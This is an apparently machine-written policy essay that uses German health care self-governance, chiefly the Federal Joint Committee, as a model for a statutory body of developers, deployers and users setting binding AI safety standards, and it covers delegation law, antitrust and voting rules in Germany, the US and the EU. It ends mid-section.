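# Setting AI safety standards through statutory bodies of affected parties: what German health care self-governance shows

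## What a corporatist standard-setting body is and what it would do for AI

A corporatist body is a body created by law in which organised interests with opposing stakes negotiate and adopt rules that bind everyone in their field. Germany runs much of its health care through one, the Federal Joint Committee (*Gemeinsamer Bundesausschuss*, or GBA). The insurers that pay for treatment and the doctors, dentists and hospitals that provide it send members to the committee, and its rules apply throughout public health insurance. Patient representatives advise the committee, and the health ministry reviews whether its rules are lawful. Germans call this arrangement *Selbstverwaltung*, or self-governance.

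Under the same design for artificial intelligence, AI developers, the deployers that pay for their models, and the people who use those models would sit on one body and together write binding safety rules. Nobody seems to have published a proposal for exactly this, so claims about how it would work for AI are inferences from health care. The two fields match poorly in places, which makes those inferences less reliable.

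### The bargain

The corporations in "corporatism" are associations of people or firms in a similar position, such as a trade union or a doctors' association, rather than big companies. Mussolini, Franco and Salazar all wanted a corporatist state, and *Theories and practices of neocorporatism* (Streeck and Kenworthy, 2005) recounts how the bodies that such regimes set up soon became a façade for dictatorship. After 1945, several European democracies kept the associations and let them govern some of their own affairs, as long as they accepted that parliament came first.

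The best-known definition of corporatism comes from the political scientist Philippe Schmitter's *Still the Century of Corporatism?* (1974), and was meant to be usable by supporters and critics alike. In the system he described, a small number of organisations each represent one of the main interests. Membership is compulsory, and the organisations are hierarchical and do not compete with one another. The state recognises, licenses or creates them, and gives each a monopoly on representing its own group. In exchange, they accept some state control over how they choose leaders and what they demand. Schmitter contrasted this with pluralism, or ordinary lobbying, in which any number of voluntary groups compete for attention and the state licenses none of them.

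Schmitter meant his definition as an ideal type that no real country would fit perfectly. Streeck and Kenworthy note that later researchers moved from rating whole countries to studying single sectors, because one industry can be corporatist while another in the same country is not. German health care is one such corporatist sector. An AI body would therefore not need a corporatist country around it, but it would need organisations roughly like those Schmitter described.

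Streeck and Schmitter (1985), in *Private interest government*, asked whether the state could hand some public tasks to interest associations in particular sectors. They used "private interest government" to mean that an organised group regulates itself for a public purpose, with the state's permission and help. The state makes the association's rules binding. In return it gets expert knowledge that it could not easily build up itself, and better compliance, because members tend to trust their own representatives more than they trust officials. The associations gain status and security, and they avoid regulation by a ministry that may understand their business badly. Streeck and Kenworthy add that the government must be able to threaten credibly to regulate directly if the associations fail. Without that threat, the associations have little reason to give up anything.

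The bargain also needs some overlap between what the group wants and what the public needs. Streeck and Schmitter (2015), in *Wspólnota, rynek, państwo*, the Polish translation of an article from 1985, argue that such overlap is more common than people think and depends partly on how the groups organise and negotiate. For AI, the overlap looks uneven. Developers share the public's interest in preventing theft of their models, and an accident at one company would hurt the reputation of the others. They have much less reason to welcome a rule that delays a profitable release.

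One objection from this literature applies directly to AI. Streeck and Schmitter observe that weak and scattered actors, such as farmers or workers, accept a deal their association has struck more readily than actors who could do well alone, through market power or influence on the state. They name capitalists and some privileged professions as the hard cases. The leading AI developers are few, rich and well connected, so they are a hard case too.

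The other objection comes from the sociologist Max Weber, as retold by Streeck and Kenworthy. A political order built on fixed groups presupposes a static society. When the economy changes quickly, someone has to keep creating new categories and moving people between them, until the system becomes unmanageable. Economic corporatism has a related weakness. Producers who write the rules resist change, and the result is a dictatorship of producers over consumers that would be tolerable only if technology were stable. Weber was criticizing a whole state organized this way, and a committee for one sector is much smaller. Still, AI technology is far from stable. A company may build models, deploy them and buy them from a rival all at once, and it is not obvious which group it should belong to.

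These arrangements also do not last forever. Dairy farming was once a prime example of private interest government, and *Breakdown and Change of Private Interest Governments* traces how such government disappeared from the sector in Austria, Britain, Germany and Switzerland.

### Four things it is not

People easily take a corporatist body for one of several more familiar arrangements. They differ in who votes and in whether the result binds.

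| Arrangement | Who votes | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Corporatist body | Organisations with opposing stakes, in seats that a law assigns | Yes, it binds everyone in the field |
| Industry regulating itself | The firms of that industry, or a single firm for itself | Only the firms that sign up, usually for as long as they wish |
| Private standards organisation | Its members; at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), national standards bodies | No, unless a law or a contract demands the standard |
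| Advisory panel | Experts or stakeholders, on the wording of their advice | No, the government may ignore it |
| Government agency | Officials; affected parties can only comment | Yes, within the agency's legal powers |

In practice, corporatist bodies can be hard to distinguish from other standard setters, because those can have state backing too. FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that oversees US securities brokers and that some people want to copy for AI, can bind its members because a public regulator backs it. European standards bodies write technical standards that carry weight under EU law. But neither has the feature that makes a body corporatist in the German sense, a law that divides the votes between organised payers and organised providers.

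In a corporatist body, interest groups make the decisions themselves and must then get their own members to comply, whereas lobbyists only try to persuade the people who decide. The same body can give some groups a vote and others only an advisory role. In Germany's Federal Joint Committee, insurers and providers vote, while patients, according to the committee, may put topics on the agenda and take part in every session but have no vote.

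### How Germany does it

German public health insurance covers 74.44 million people, about 89 percent of the population, and spent 336 billion euros on benefits in 2025, according to *Kennzahlen der gesetzlichen Krankenversicherung* (2026) from the GKV-Spitzenverband, the insurers' national association. The insurers are called sickness funds, and their number has fallen from 1,221 in 1993 to 93 now. Most compete for members. *Mitglieder, mitversicherte Angehörige und Krankenstand* (2026), the monthly count by the health ministry (Bundesgesundheitsministerium), lists 34 funds open to people nationwide, 38 open in certain regions and 21 closed to the general public.

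The German health insurance funds compete for members, but a law puts all of them into one national association that represents them. Rivalry between AI developers therefore need not rule out a common bench, though no such law exists for them.

Doctors are organised even more tightly. An office-based doctor who wants to treat publicly insured patients must join a regional association and pay its fees (Schmitt 2023, *New governance of the digital health agency*). The association negotiates with the funds and divides the money among its members. It can promise that its members will comply because a doctor who leaves can no longer treat publicly insured patients, who make up nine-tenths of the population. Hospitals fit the model less neatly because their federation is an ordinary registered association, but it still takes part in self-governance.

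This system grew out of conflict rather than a theory of good government. Doctors and funds fought from the 1890s on, with several strikes, until an agreement in 1913 set up joint commissions where the two sides could negotiate. The government liked the arrangement, Schmitt writes, because it could deal with a single group and leave the leaders of both sides to manage the conflict. The Federal Joint Committee dates from 1 January 2004, when a reform law merged the older committees of doctors, dentists, hospitals and funds. AI has no similar history of strikes and collective negotiation. Developers and their customers deal with each other by contract, so a legislature that wanted an AI body would probably have to create the associations as well as the committee.

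The committee's main instrument is the directive, a rule that binds insurers, providers and patients. Its 13 members decide by vote what the law's general promise of adequate and cost-effective care means in a given case (Federal Joint Committee, 2015). For example, an annex to its directive on medicines sorts drugs with comparable effects into groups, and the funds' association then sets a reference price for each group, which is the most a fund will pay. The committee may form a group only if several comparable drugs have approval for the same disease.

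In 2024 the Federal Joint Committee formed a reference price group for the DPP-4 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs that includes sitagliptin. One manufacturer did not lower its price to the new limit. The committee describes a patient whose doctor told her that her usual tablets would now cost her an extra 63.39 euros, a charge she could avoid by switching to another product with the same active ingredient. The decision looks technical, but reference prices as a whole save the funds an average of 3.8 billion euros a year.

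Organisations representing the funds, doctors, dentists and hospitals vote on the German committee. Drug makers, whose products the committee judges, have no seat. The German precedent therefore does not straightforwardly support giving AI developers a vote. If a developer resembles a hospital, which delivers a service and knows how the work is done, it should have a vote. But if it is more like a drug maker, which sells a product to the voting groups, the German approach would be to hear its views without letting it vote.

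### What there would be to regulate

An AI safety practice is something that a developer or deployer does to prevent serious harm. A standard could cover at least these:

- testing a model before release for dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and fixing in advance which results block the release;
- protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, from theft;
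- building safeguards against misuse and letting outsiders try to break them;
- monitoring models in use, above all those that act on their own for hours, and keeping the means to shut them down;
- reporting serious incidents to an authority and to other developers;
- opening the developer's tests and safety claims to outside auditors;
- on the deployer's side, limiting what a system may access and deciding which actions need a person's approval.

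AI developers now set most of their own safety standards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy that ties certain safeguards to certain capabilities, and each can rewrite its own policy. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. Such laws require developers to test their models but largely leave the choice of tests, and what counts as passing, to the developers or to later guidance. The Federal Joint Committee fills a similar gap in German health care when it turns the requirement of "adequate" care into a list of diabetes drugs, and filling this gap is the most natural job for a corporatist AI body.

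### Speed, capture and evidence

Whether the body could do that job credibly depends on three tests.

Speed here means issuing and revising rules while the technology they cover is still in use. Streeck and Schmitter concede that corporatist bargaining takes time, because the parties adjust their positions step by step until all of them can ratify a package. Delay was a serious problem in German digital health, a field close to AI. In 2005 the organisations of health insurance funds and providers took charge of gematik, a company that was to build the digital network for health care, including electronic patient records. Decisions needed 67 percent of the votes, and Schmitt reports that payers and providers routinely blocked each other's proposals. The health ministry ended the deadlock by taking 51 percent of the votes in 2019, and the patient record reached patients in 2021. But only 1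 percent of the publicly insured were using it in 2023, which Schmitt attributes to an opt-in design and a poor roll-out.

The Federal Joint Committee has largely the same member organisations and, by its own account, reaches decisions even when talks are stuck, because a majority is enough and impartial members also vote. The difference between the two bodies suggests that voting rules matter as much as which organisations are members.

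Capture means that a rule-maker favours the interests of the parties it regulates or of its own members. A corporatist body is exposed to this by design, since the regulated parties hold seats on it. The safeguard is that the other side has opposing interests and will object. This works when both sides know enough to object and a bad rule would hurt one of them. A health insurer has reason to object to a useless operation because it would have to pay for it. But a company that buys an AI service may want it cheap and soon, just as the developer does, and a dangerous model may harm people who are customers of neither.

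The test of evidence covers what a rule must be based on and what happens while evidence is missing. The Federal Joint Committee bases its decisions on scientific assessments, for which it draws on independent institutes. It also has a default rule for what is allowed in the meantime. Publicly insured patients can get a new prescription drug as soon as it has market approval, before the review of whether it works better than existing treatment. That is tolerable because another authority has already checked that the drug is safe enough to sell. Most AI models reach the market without any such approval, so an AI body that copied the German default would assess their dangers only after release.

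## How a legislature hands over the power to make binding rules

Parliament passed a law that lets the Federal Joint Committee stop hospitals from performing an operation at the insurers' expense. The same law limits what the committee may decide and determines who can overrule it. An AI body would need its own law, and courts would check its rules against that law.

### From statute to directive

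The German law is Book V of the Social Code (*Sozialgesetzbuch V*). Section 91 creates the committee and makes its decisions binding. Section 92 lists the subjects on which it adopts directives, including medicines, treatment methods and the number of doctors a region needs. Section 94 governs what happens to a directive after the committee adopts it.

Besides this general mandate, parliament gives the committee specific assignments, many of them with deadlines. The committee has two years to assess a new treatment method for doctors' practices and three years for one used in hospitals. It has two years to set a minimum volume, the number of cases a hospital must expect to treat each year before it may offer a procedure. When Germany's vaccination commission recommends a vaccine, the committee has two months to settle what the funds will pay for. The chair lists such periods in *Bericht des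 unparteiischen Vorsitzenden des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses* (2026), an annual report due to the Bundestag's health committee by 31 March. Since 2015 the law has required the chair to explain each missed deadline in this report.

Nine subcommittees and about 70 working groups prepare the decisions in private. The 13 voting members then decide, usually in public session, and the committee sends the directive with its written reasons to the health ministry. The ministry has two months to object. It can also ask for more information or let the directive pass on conditions. A directive that passes this review appears in the Federal Gazette and takes effect. If the committee fails to adopt a necessary directive in time, or to correct a fault by the ministry's deadline, the ministry can write the directive itself. Streeck and Kenworthy consider this credible threat of direct regulation essential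 to the corporatist bargain.

The ministry may object only if a directive breaks the law. A dispute over breast cancer treatment settled this point, and Universität Marburg's *Fall 13*, a teaching case for law students, reprints much of the judgment. In November 2004 the committee excluded proton therapy, a form of radiation, from the breast cancer treatments that hospitals could provide at the funds' expense. The ministry objected in January 2005 because it thought the committee should have drawn on existing studies of conventional radiation and had given too little weight to the milder side effects of protons. The committee sued the ministry, which supervises it, and won in three successive courts, ending with the Federal Social Court on 6 May 2009.

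That court held that the ministry may check whether a directive is lawful, but may not replace the committee's judgment with its own. Judges similarly ask only whether the statute authorises the directive, whether the committee followed the required procedure, and whether it stayed within its discretion. The committee had done so here, since nobody had shown that proton therapy worked for breast cancer, and the committee did not have to prove that it was useless.

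The ministry helps decide how the committee evaluates treatments in general, but mostly leaves the results for individual treatments to the committee. The ministry must approve the committee's rules of procedure, which include the standards for weighing evidence, and it may consider more than their legality in its review.

Germany has also tried stricter supervision. A 1932 ordinance required the labour minister's consent to the rules of an earlier committee of doctors and funds. A 1955 law replaced consent with the present right to object. In 2016 a government draft again moved toward reviewing the content of rules. Today's committee protested that the ministry would have to retrace the substance of every rule and would need many times its existing staff to do it (GBA 2016).

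Applied to AI, the chain would start with a statute that names the subjects the body may regulate, such as tests for dangerous capabilities or the security of model weights. The statute would also set deadlines and name an agency that reviews each standard and can write one itself if the body does not deliver. The delays that can come with legal-only review would matter more in AI. The proton dispute lasted more than four years, longer than most AI models stay in use.

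### Why the rules bind people who never joined

Doctors belong to an association that sends people to the committee, but patients do not, and many people whose work the directives affect are not represented either. The directives still bind them because parliament ordered it. Heberlein (2013) explains that since 1 January 2004 the statute itself has made the committee's decisions binding on all providers, funds and insured people.

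Directives also define what care patients are entitled to, because the law describes it only in general terms. A chart by GBA (2023) ranks directives below federal statutes and ministerial regulations, and above the contracts and by-laws of the funds and the doctors' associations. A fund therefore cannot use a contract to avoid a directive, but parliament can change a directive at any time.

The legislature sometimes tries to change what the Federal Joint Committee has decided. In December 2025 the committee set the conditions under which pharmacists may replace an expensive biological drug with a cheaper near-copy. Josef Hecken, then its chair, had spent a year getting insurers and providers to agree, and the health ministry did not object. In an interview in Presseagentur Gesundheit's *Operation Gesundheitswesen* (2026), Hecken complained that an amendment to a pharmacy bill now seemed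 to give up the savings, which he put at two billion euros a year.

For AI, the main advantage of a statute over a voluntary agreement is that it can bind developers that refuse to join any association, foreign developers that sell into the country, and developers founded after the vote. But these developers have the best reason to complain that they had no part in writing the rules.

### Who gave them the right?

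German constitutional law normally traces public power back to voters through an unbroken chain. Voters elect parliament, parliament chooses the government, and ministers appoint and instruct officials. The committee does not fit this chain because associations of funds and providers choose ten of its voting members and agree on the three impartial ones, and no minister can give any of them orders.

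A woman with a chronic disease of the bladder wall took this objection to the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) after her fund refused to pay for a medical device because it was not on the committee's list. The court dismissed her complaint as inadmissible on 10 November 2015 (*1 BvR 2056/12*). It found that she had repeated general doubts about the committee without examining the specific power on which the list rested.

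The judges added that the general doubts about the committee's democratic legitimacy were "weighty". They did not rule on the legitimacy of the committee as a whole, because the answer may differ from one directive to the next. The committee might have enough legitimacy for a directive that mildly affects people who took part in making it, but not for one that deeply affects outsiders who had no chance to take part. The court wrote that legitimacy depends above all on how far the statute guides the committee's decisions.

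The court gave criteria but did not decide whether any of the committee's existing powers goes too far, how strongly outsiders must be affected before the effect counts, or how detailed the statutory guidance has to be.

In an opinion published by the health ministry, the law professor Kingreen, one of the committee's main critics, concludes that the committee lacks sufficient legitimacy to issue generally binding directives whose effect on outsiders reaches a certain intensity. Outsiders here are insured people and providers without representation on the committee. He proposes adding a step in which the health ministry declares each directive generally binding, so that a minister answerable to parliament takes responsibility for it.

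The best defence of self-governance is the Federal Social Court's proton judgment. The court argued that self-governance gives those affected a real say, brings in expertise that the administration lacks, and makes it easier to balance interests. These advantages justify moving rule-making out of the ministry, and they shrink the more a minister decides the content. In the court's view, a parliament that wants a different result should pass a law or authorise the ministry to issue a regulation under its own name, rather than let officials write their preferences into directives that another body formally issues. The court also rejected the argument that the constitution requires ministerial control over content. It read a 2002 ruling of the Federal Constitutional Court as requiring only that democratically appointed officials supervise the self-governing body.

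This defence works well for hospitals and doctors, who vote through their federations. It works less well for patients, who have a voice on the committee but no vote, and it barely works for people who have neither. The constitutional court had doubts in those cases.

An AI safety body would mostly fall on the difficult side of that line, because the people who would suffer from a catastrophe are mostly strangers to the developer and its customers. In the same decision, the German constitutional court restated the state's duty to protect life and health. A legislature that leaves this protection to a private bargain remains responsible for the outcome. At least in Germany, it is therefore too narrow to argue that a safety standard binds only developers, who would have seats, and that a lax standard imposes nothing on the public.

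### Three states against the committee

In August 2025 the states of Baden-Württemberg, Schleswig-Holstein and Saxony-Anhalt went to the Federal Constitutional Court over three of the committee's rules. The German Hospital Federation, DKG (2025), described them in its journal:

- Hospitals must treat at least 25 newborns a year weighing under 1,250 grams if they want payment for such care. The minimum was 14 until 2022 and 20 in 2023.
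- The minimum for stem cell transplants from a donor rose from 22 to 40 a year in 2025.
- Psychiatric hospitals must employ minimum numbers of therapeutic staff, which only about half of them managed at the end of 2023.

The states object mainly on grounds of federalism. The constitution makes hospital planning their job, and they argue that the committee takes it over when its rules bar a hospital they consider necessary from treating premature babies. They also object that they can grant exceptions only through a cumbersome procedure.

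Baden-Württemberg had commissioned a legal opinion, whose findings are narrower than the political rhetoric. In *Die Rechtmäßigkeit der Mm-R und der PPP-RL des G-BA*, the Munich law firm Seufert Rechtsanwälte (2024) accepts that minimum volumes are constitutional in principle. But it considers it unconstitutional to require a state to get the insurers' associations' consent before exempting a hospital to keep care available in a region. It also doubts that the committee gave enough attention to how many such babies are born when it set the minimum at 25. In its view, staffing rules become unlawful if a shortage of workers makes them impossible to meet and the penalties are disproportionate.

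Hecken replied that minimum volumes concern patient safety and have nothing to do with planning, because they reduce deaths and complications in especially risky procedures. The Patientenvertretung im Gemeinsamen Bundesausschuss, which represents patients, sided with the committee and warned in *Patientenorganisationen warnen* (2025) that the lawsuit endangers the quality of care. The hospital federation supports minimum volumes as an instrument, but welcomed the lawsuit as a way to clarify the limits of the committee's power.

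The case was still pending on 10 June 2026, when Hecken mentioned it in his farewell interview. He described it as a test of whether the committee has the democratic legitimacy to exclude hospitals from certain services at all. If the court decides the case on that broad ground, the ruling will matter far beyond the care of newborns. The court could also rule only on the exemption clause and leave the question of legitimacy as it stood in 2015.

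Any federal state that copies the design for AI would face the same conflict. California already has a law for large AI developers, and a national body's standards would overlap with it from the start. The founding statute would have to settle whether the national standard replaces state rules or only sets a minimum, and who may grant exceptions. Seufert's objection is a reason not to give the other bench a veto over exceptions.

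### Questions that parliament should keep

When the interviewers asked Hecken about his failures, he also named his hardest decision, which concerned the non-invasive prenatal test. The test looks for chromosomal conditions such as Down syndrome in a pregnant woman's blood. He considers whether public insurance should pay for it a fundamental ethical question, because the result may lead a woman to end the pregnancy. He thought parliament should have decided and said he had pressed it to do so for four years, but the committee ended up making the decision. According to Hecken, very young women now use the test almost routinely, although the statistical risk is higher for women over 35 or 40.

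This account comes from the man who had to make the decision, and politicians may remember it differently. It still shows a weakness in the chain, because Book V gives the ministry a remedy when the committee fails to act, but the committee has no comparable remedy when parliament fails to act.

Hecken made the same distinction when interviewers asked him about money. The committee assesses whether a treatment benefits patients, regardless of its cost. If parliament limited what a healthy year of life may cost, he would apply the limit. Without such a law, he said, setting a limit would go beyond the committee's democratic legitimacy.

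A question is technical if people with different values could settle it by looking at the same evidence, and it is a value choice if they would still disagree after agreeing on the facts. For example, how accurately a blood test detects Down syndrome is a technical question, but whether the public should pay for the test is a value choice. Most rules involve some of both. Research can estimate how survival improves when a hospital treats more premature babies, but choosing a minimum of 25 rather than 20 also means deciding how far parents should have to travel.

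Applied to AI, the distinction gives roughly this division of labour:

| Question for AI | Who should answer it | Closest German counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk of mass death is acceptable in return for more capable models? | Parliament | The highest price for a healthy year of life |
| May a developer release a model while evidence about a serious danger is missing? | Parliament | Whether doctors may use a new method at the funds' expense before anyone has assessed it |
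| Which tests show that a model gives real help with a biological weapon? | The body | Which studies show that a treatment works |
| How must a developer protect its model weights? | The body | Which staff and equipment a procedure requires |

The top row is the hard one. Suppose a parliament decides that a model may not create more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing a million people. Nobody can currently measure such a probability for an AI model, so the limit alone would not rule out any model. The body would choose the tests and the pass marks, and so, in practice, the level of risk, in discussions that most people would see as purely technical.

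A legislature can reduce this problem by deciding things that do not depend on an exact probability. It can name the harms that count and decide who has to prove what. Under Book V, the funds pay for a new method in doctors' practices only after the committee has approved it, but in hospitals they pay until the committee excludes it. Parliament set these defaults, and the committee works within them. For the most dangerous AI capabilities, a law could forbid release until the developer has passed the body's tests. For ordinary risks, it could allow release until the body objects. Legislators can choose between these rules according to how much risk society will tolerate, without estimating exact probabilities.

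A law for AI should also provide for the situation Hecken faced. It could let the body refer a question back to parliament, and it could also set the rule that applies until parliament answers. If that rule were cautious, legislators who avoided the question would delay a release, and the developer would press them to decide.

### Would American courts accept it?

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and courts are especially suspicious when Congress passes some of it to private parties. The leading case, *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), concerned an arrangement much like a corporatist body. A 1935 law allowed the producers of more than two thirds of the country's coal, together with representatives of more than half of the miners, to agree on maximum working hours that would then apply to the rest. The Supreme Court struck the arrangement down, calling it "legislative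 delegation in its most obnoxious form". Its main objection was that the law gave power to private people whose interests might conflict with those of the competitors they would regulate.

Congress rewrote the coal law, and in 1940 the Court upheld the new version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*. Boards of producers could still propose minimum prices, but a public commission set them. Since then, American law has let private bodies draft rules, advise, and even run much of the daily work, as long as a government agency stays in charge.

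The dispute over horse racing shows how much control the agency needs. In 2020 Congress let a private authority write safety and anti-doping rules for the sport, and the Federal Trade Commission had to approve any rule consistent with the statute. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that this was unconstitutional because the commission could not question the authority's policy choices. Congress then gave the commission the power to change the rules, and appeals courts accepted the revised rulemaking arrangement. FINRA, which oversees US securities brokers, has operated under similar control by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for decades. But in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), an appeals court provisionally stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

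The Supreme Court most recently ruled on this kind of delegation in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. A private company, whose board includes people from the industry and from groups that receive the money, calculates how much the fund needs each quarter. The Court upheld the system by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that the company makes projections and gives advice, and that the Federal Communications Commission can revise the figures and remains responsible for them. It also found that the statute gave the commission enough guidance.

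That ruling helps the case for a body on which affected groups sit together. But under German legal supervision, the public supervisor may check the rules only against the statute, which is the flaw the appeals court found in the first horse-racing law. In the Federal Social Court's view, ministerial control over content would undermine the reasons for having self-governance, whereas American courts consider private participation lawful because of such control. An American AI body would therefore resemble the German committee of 1932, whose rules needed a minister's consent.

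Congress could avoid the problem by making the body part of the government, but people who hold significant and continuing federal power must receive their posts from the president, a court or the head of a department. Associations could therefore suggest members but not appoint them. Congress would also have to write the most important parts itself. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides questions of vast economic and political significance, and whether to block the release of leading AI models would surely be such a question.

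### The limits in Europe

European Union law on delegation starts from the Court of Justice's ruling in *Meroni* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let two private bodies manage a scrap metal fund. The court ruled that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers that it could supervise strictly. It could not delegate wide discretion, since that would shift responsibility for policy to someone else. The court relaxed this somewhat in 2014, when it allowed the EU's securities markets authority to ban certain short sales in emergencies, because the legislation spelled out the conditions and courts could review the result. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union draws a similar line between technical detail and value choice. The legislature may let the Commission supplement a law, but must decide the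 law's essential elements itself.

EU law contains one truly corporatist procedure. In social policy, employers' associations and trade unions can negotiate an agreement at European level and ask the Council to make it binding. This procedure produced the EU's first rules on parental leave in 1996. An association of small businesses that had been left out of the talks sued, and the EU's lower court explained that, because the European Parliament does not vote on such a law, the law is democratic only if the Commission and the Council check that the signatories are representative enough. The procedure covers only social policy, so an AI version would need a separate legal basis.

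The AI Act already goes some way in this direction. Developers, experts and civil society groups helped draft a code of practice for general-purpose models, and the Commission may give such a code general validity across the Union. Kingreen's proposal for Germany has much the same form, with private parties writing the text and a public authority adopting it. Developers can use a code to show compliance with the Act, but they may choose another way.

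The AI Act also makes it hard for a single member state to be the first to set up a statutory body for AI standards. It harmonises the rules for the whole internal market, and member states may restrict AI products further only where the Act allows it. Germany, which has the most experience with such bodies, therefore probably could not create one with power over AI models on its own.

### Rivals who agree to slow down

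A statutory mandate would also help with competition law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders, by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, made an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

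The lawsuit points to a real difficulty, whatever its outcome. US antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise among the leading developers to delay their next models could look like an agreement to limit output, and a good motive is a weak defence. Companies may lobby together for a law, but the antitrust immunity for lobbying does not cover everything they do in a standards organisation. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused this immunity to makers of steel conduit who had packed a private association's meeting with new members to vote down a competing plastic product.

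A statute changes how the law treats the same conversation. Developers who follow a binding public rule are obeying the law, so there is no private promise for a plaintiff to attack. Congress could also write an exemption into the founding statute for the negotiations that lead to the rule, limited to the body's meetings and the subjects on its list. The exemption would not cover prices or side deals about who releases which model when. It would not cover earlier conduct unless Congress made it retroactive, so it would do little for the companies already in court.

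The antitrust exemption would need a supervisor who reviews the substance of decisions and can veto or change them. The Supreme Court developed this requirement for boards set up by the states. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), a state board made up mostly of practising dentists had driven cheaper teeth-whitening businesses out of the market. The Court denied the board immunity because no state official actively supervised it. Congress could write a looser exemption for a federal body, but a court would examine it closely, and the constitutional cases on private delegation require similar control anyway.

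European competition law also limits corporatist bodies whose members bargain for their own industry. In *Reiff* (1993), the Court of Justice examined German boards that set binding freight rates for all road hauliers and whose members the industry proposed. The court accepted the system because the members acted as independent experts in the public interest and the minister could replace their decision with his own. It would have taken a different view of delegates who negotiate a price for their own industry. An AI bench that bargains openly for its developers would be closer to those delegates, so a European statute would have to require members to serve the public interest and give a public authority the final decision.

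In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust specialists who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be enough for companies that want to share test results or warn each other about an attack, but not for a rule that makes them all wait, because agency guidance does not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

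## Who gets a seat and a vote

A legislature that creates a corporatist body must decide who sits on it and how many votes each group gets. In Germany, payers and providers have equal numbers of votes, so neither side can win alone.

### Thirteen votes

The G-BA's *Geschäftsordnung* (2026), its rules of procedure, gives the plenary 13 members with one vote each. The insurers' national association appoints five of them. The hospital federation and the national association of office-based doctors appoint two each and the dentists' association appoints one, so the providers also have five. The other three are the chair and two more impartial members. The members appointed by the associations serve six-year terms in an honorary capacity. They do not have to follow instructions when they vote, but the hospital federation, for example, is unlikely to appoint someone who disagrees with it about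 hospitals. The impartial members normally work for the committee full time.

The subject of a decision determines which provider groups hold the five provider votes. According to Hecken, since 1 February 2012 provider groups that a decision does not affect have had no vote on it, and the affected groups divide the five votes among themselves. An annex to the rules now allocates the votes for more than 80 directives and types of decision. Dentists have all five votes on dentures, office-based doctors have them on vaccinations, and hospitals have them on minimum volumes. Hospitals and office-based doctors share the votes on prescription drugs, and all three groups vote on sick notes. The insurers vote on everything because they pay in every case.

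This stops the dentists from trading their vote on a hospital rule for the hospitals' support on dentures. It does not let any provider group write its own rules, because the other members can outvote it. For example, when the committee sets the number of premature babies a hospital must treat, the hospitals cast all five provider votes, but the insurers and two impartial members can outvote them.

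Both benches bring proposals, and the three impartial members can jointly submit their own draft decision. Each impartial member can also have the committee's staff prepare an application to assess a treatment. A question can therefore come to a vote even if both benches would rather avoid it.

### Groups that advise but do not vote

Several other groups take part without a vote, and their rights differ a good deal.

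| Group | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Patient organisations | Table items, join the discussion, be in the room during the vote |
| State governments | The same, but only on planning the supply of doctors and on quality rules; they must also agree to new working groups and outside experts |
| Private health insurers, the German Medical Association, the nursing council | Attend when the committee discusses certain quality rules |
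| Drug and device makers | Comment on drafts that concern their products |

Patients have the widest rights of these groups. Up to five patient representatives attend a plenary session, and usually up to five more can come when the agenda is long. If a recognised patient organisation submits an agenda item, the committee must discuss its substance at the next session. The representatives can also pause a session before a vote to confer, if all of them who are present ask to.

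Patients had almost none of these rights before the reform that created the committee. Köster (2013) writes that patient organisations could hardly influence the earlier committees except by sending in comments, while insurers and providers each claimed to represent patients' interests. The reform gave patients their present rights but no vote. Köster writes that associations gain influence through persuasion, negotiation and pressure. Without a vote, patient representatives have little to offer in a negotiation, so they depend mostly on good arguments and public attention.

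The recognised organisations must agree on whom they send. Under the ordinance quoted by Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a consumer advice centre, at least half of the representatives should be personally affected by the subject. The G-BA rules give the organisations, not the representatives, the right to table items.

The weak point of patient representation is funding. The Patientenvertretung im G-BA (2023) counted about 300 patient representatives at federal level, most of them volunteers, and complained that their organisations received no extra funding for the work. The associations they sit opposite have paid specialists. Advisory members without staff can still embarrass the voting members, but they will rarely catch a flaw in a technical annex.

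Politicians have considered giving patients more say. In 2023 the patient organisations answered a proposal for a patient "veto right" with a list of demands. BAG SELBSTHILFE (2024), a federation of self-help groups, commented on a draft law that covered a veto and a wider right to propose items. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Gesundheitsversorgung in der Kommune* (2024), the bill that the government sent to parliament that June, was meant to strengthen the position of both patients and nurses on the committee. The plenary's voting rules of July 2026 contain no patient veto, and the nursing council still has only the right to attend on quality matters.

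A group can have more than a right to attend without having a vote, as a proposal for nurses shows. *Änderungsanträge*, a set of amendments to a nursing bill by the Green party (Bündnis 90/Die Grünen), would have given nursing organisations the rights that the states already have to put items on the agenda and be present at the vote. A subcommittee would also have needed their agreement before it set up a working group or appointed experts. That last right could matter a great deal on an AI body, because the people who pick the experts for a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons have more influence on the test than someone who votes on the finished text.

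### What a vote is worth

A decision normally needs seven votes. The two benches together have ten, so they can pass anything they agree on. If only one bench supports a decision, it needs the votes of two of the three impartial members.

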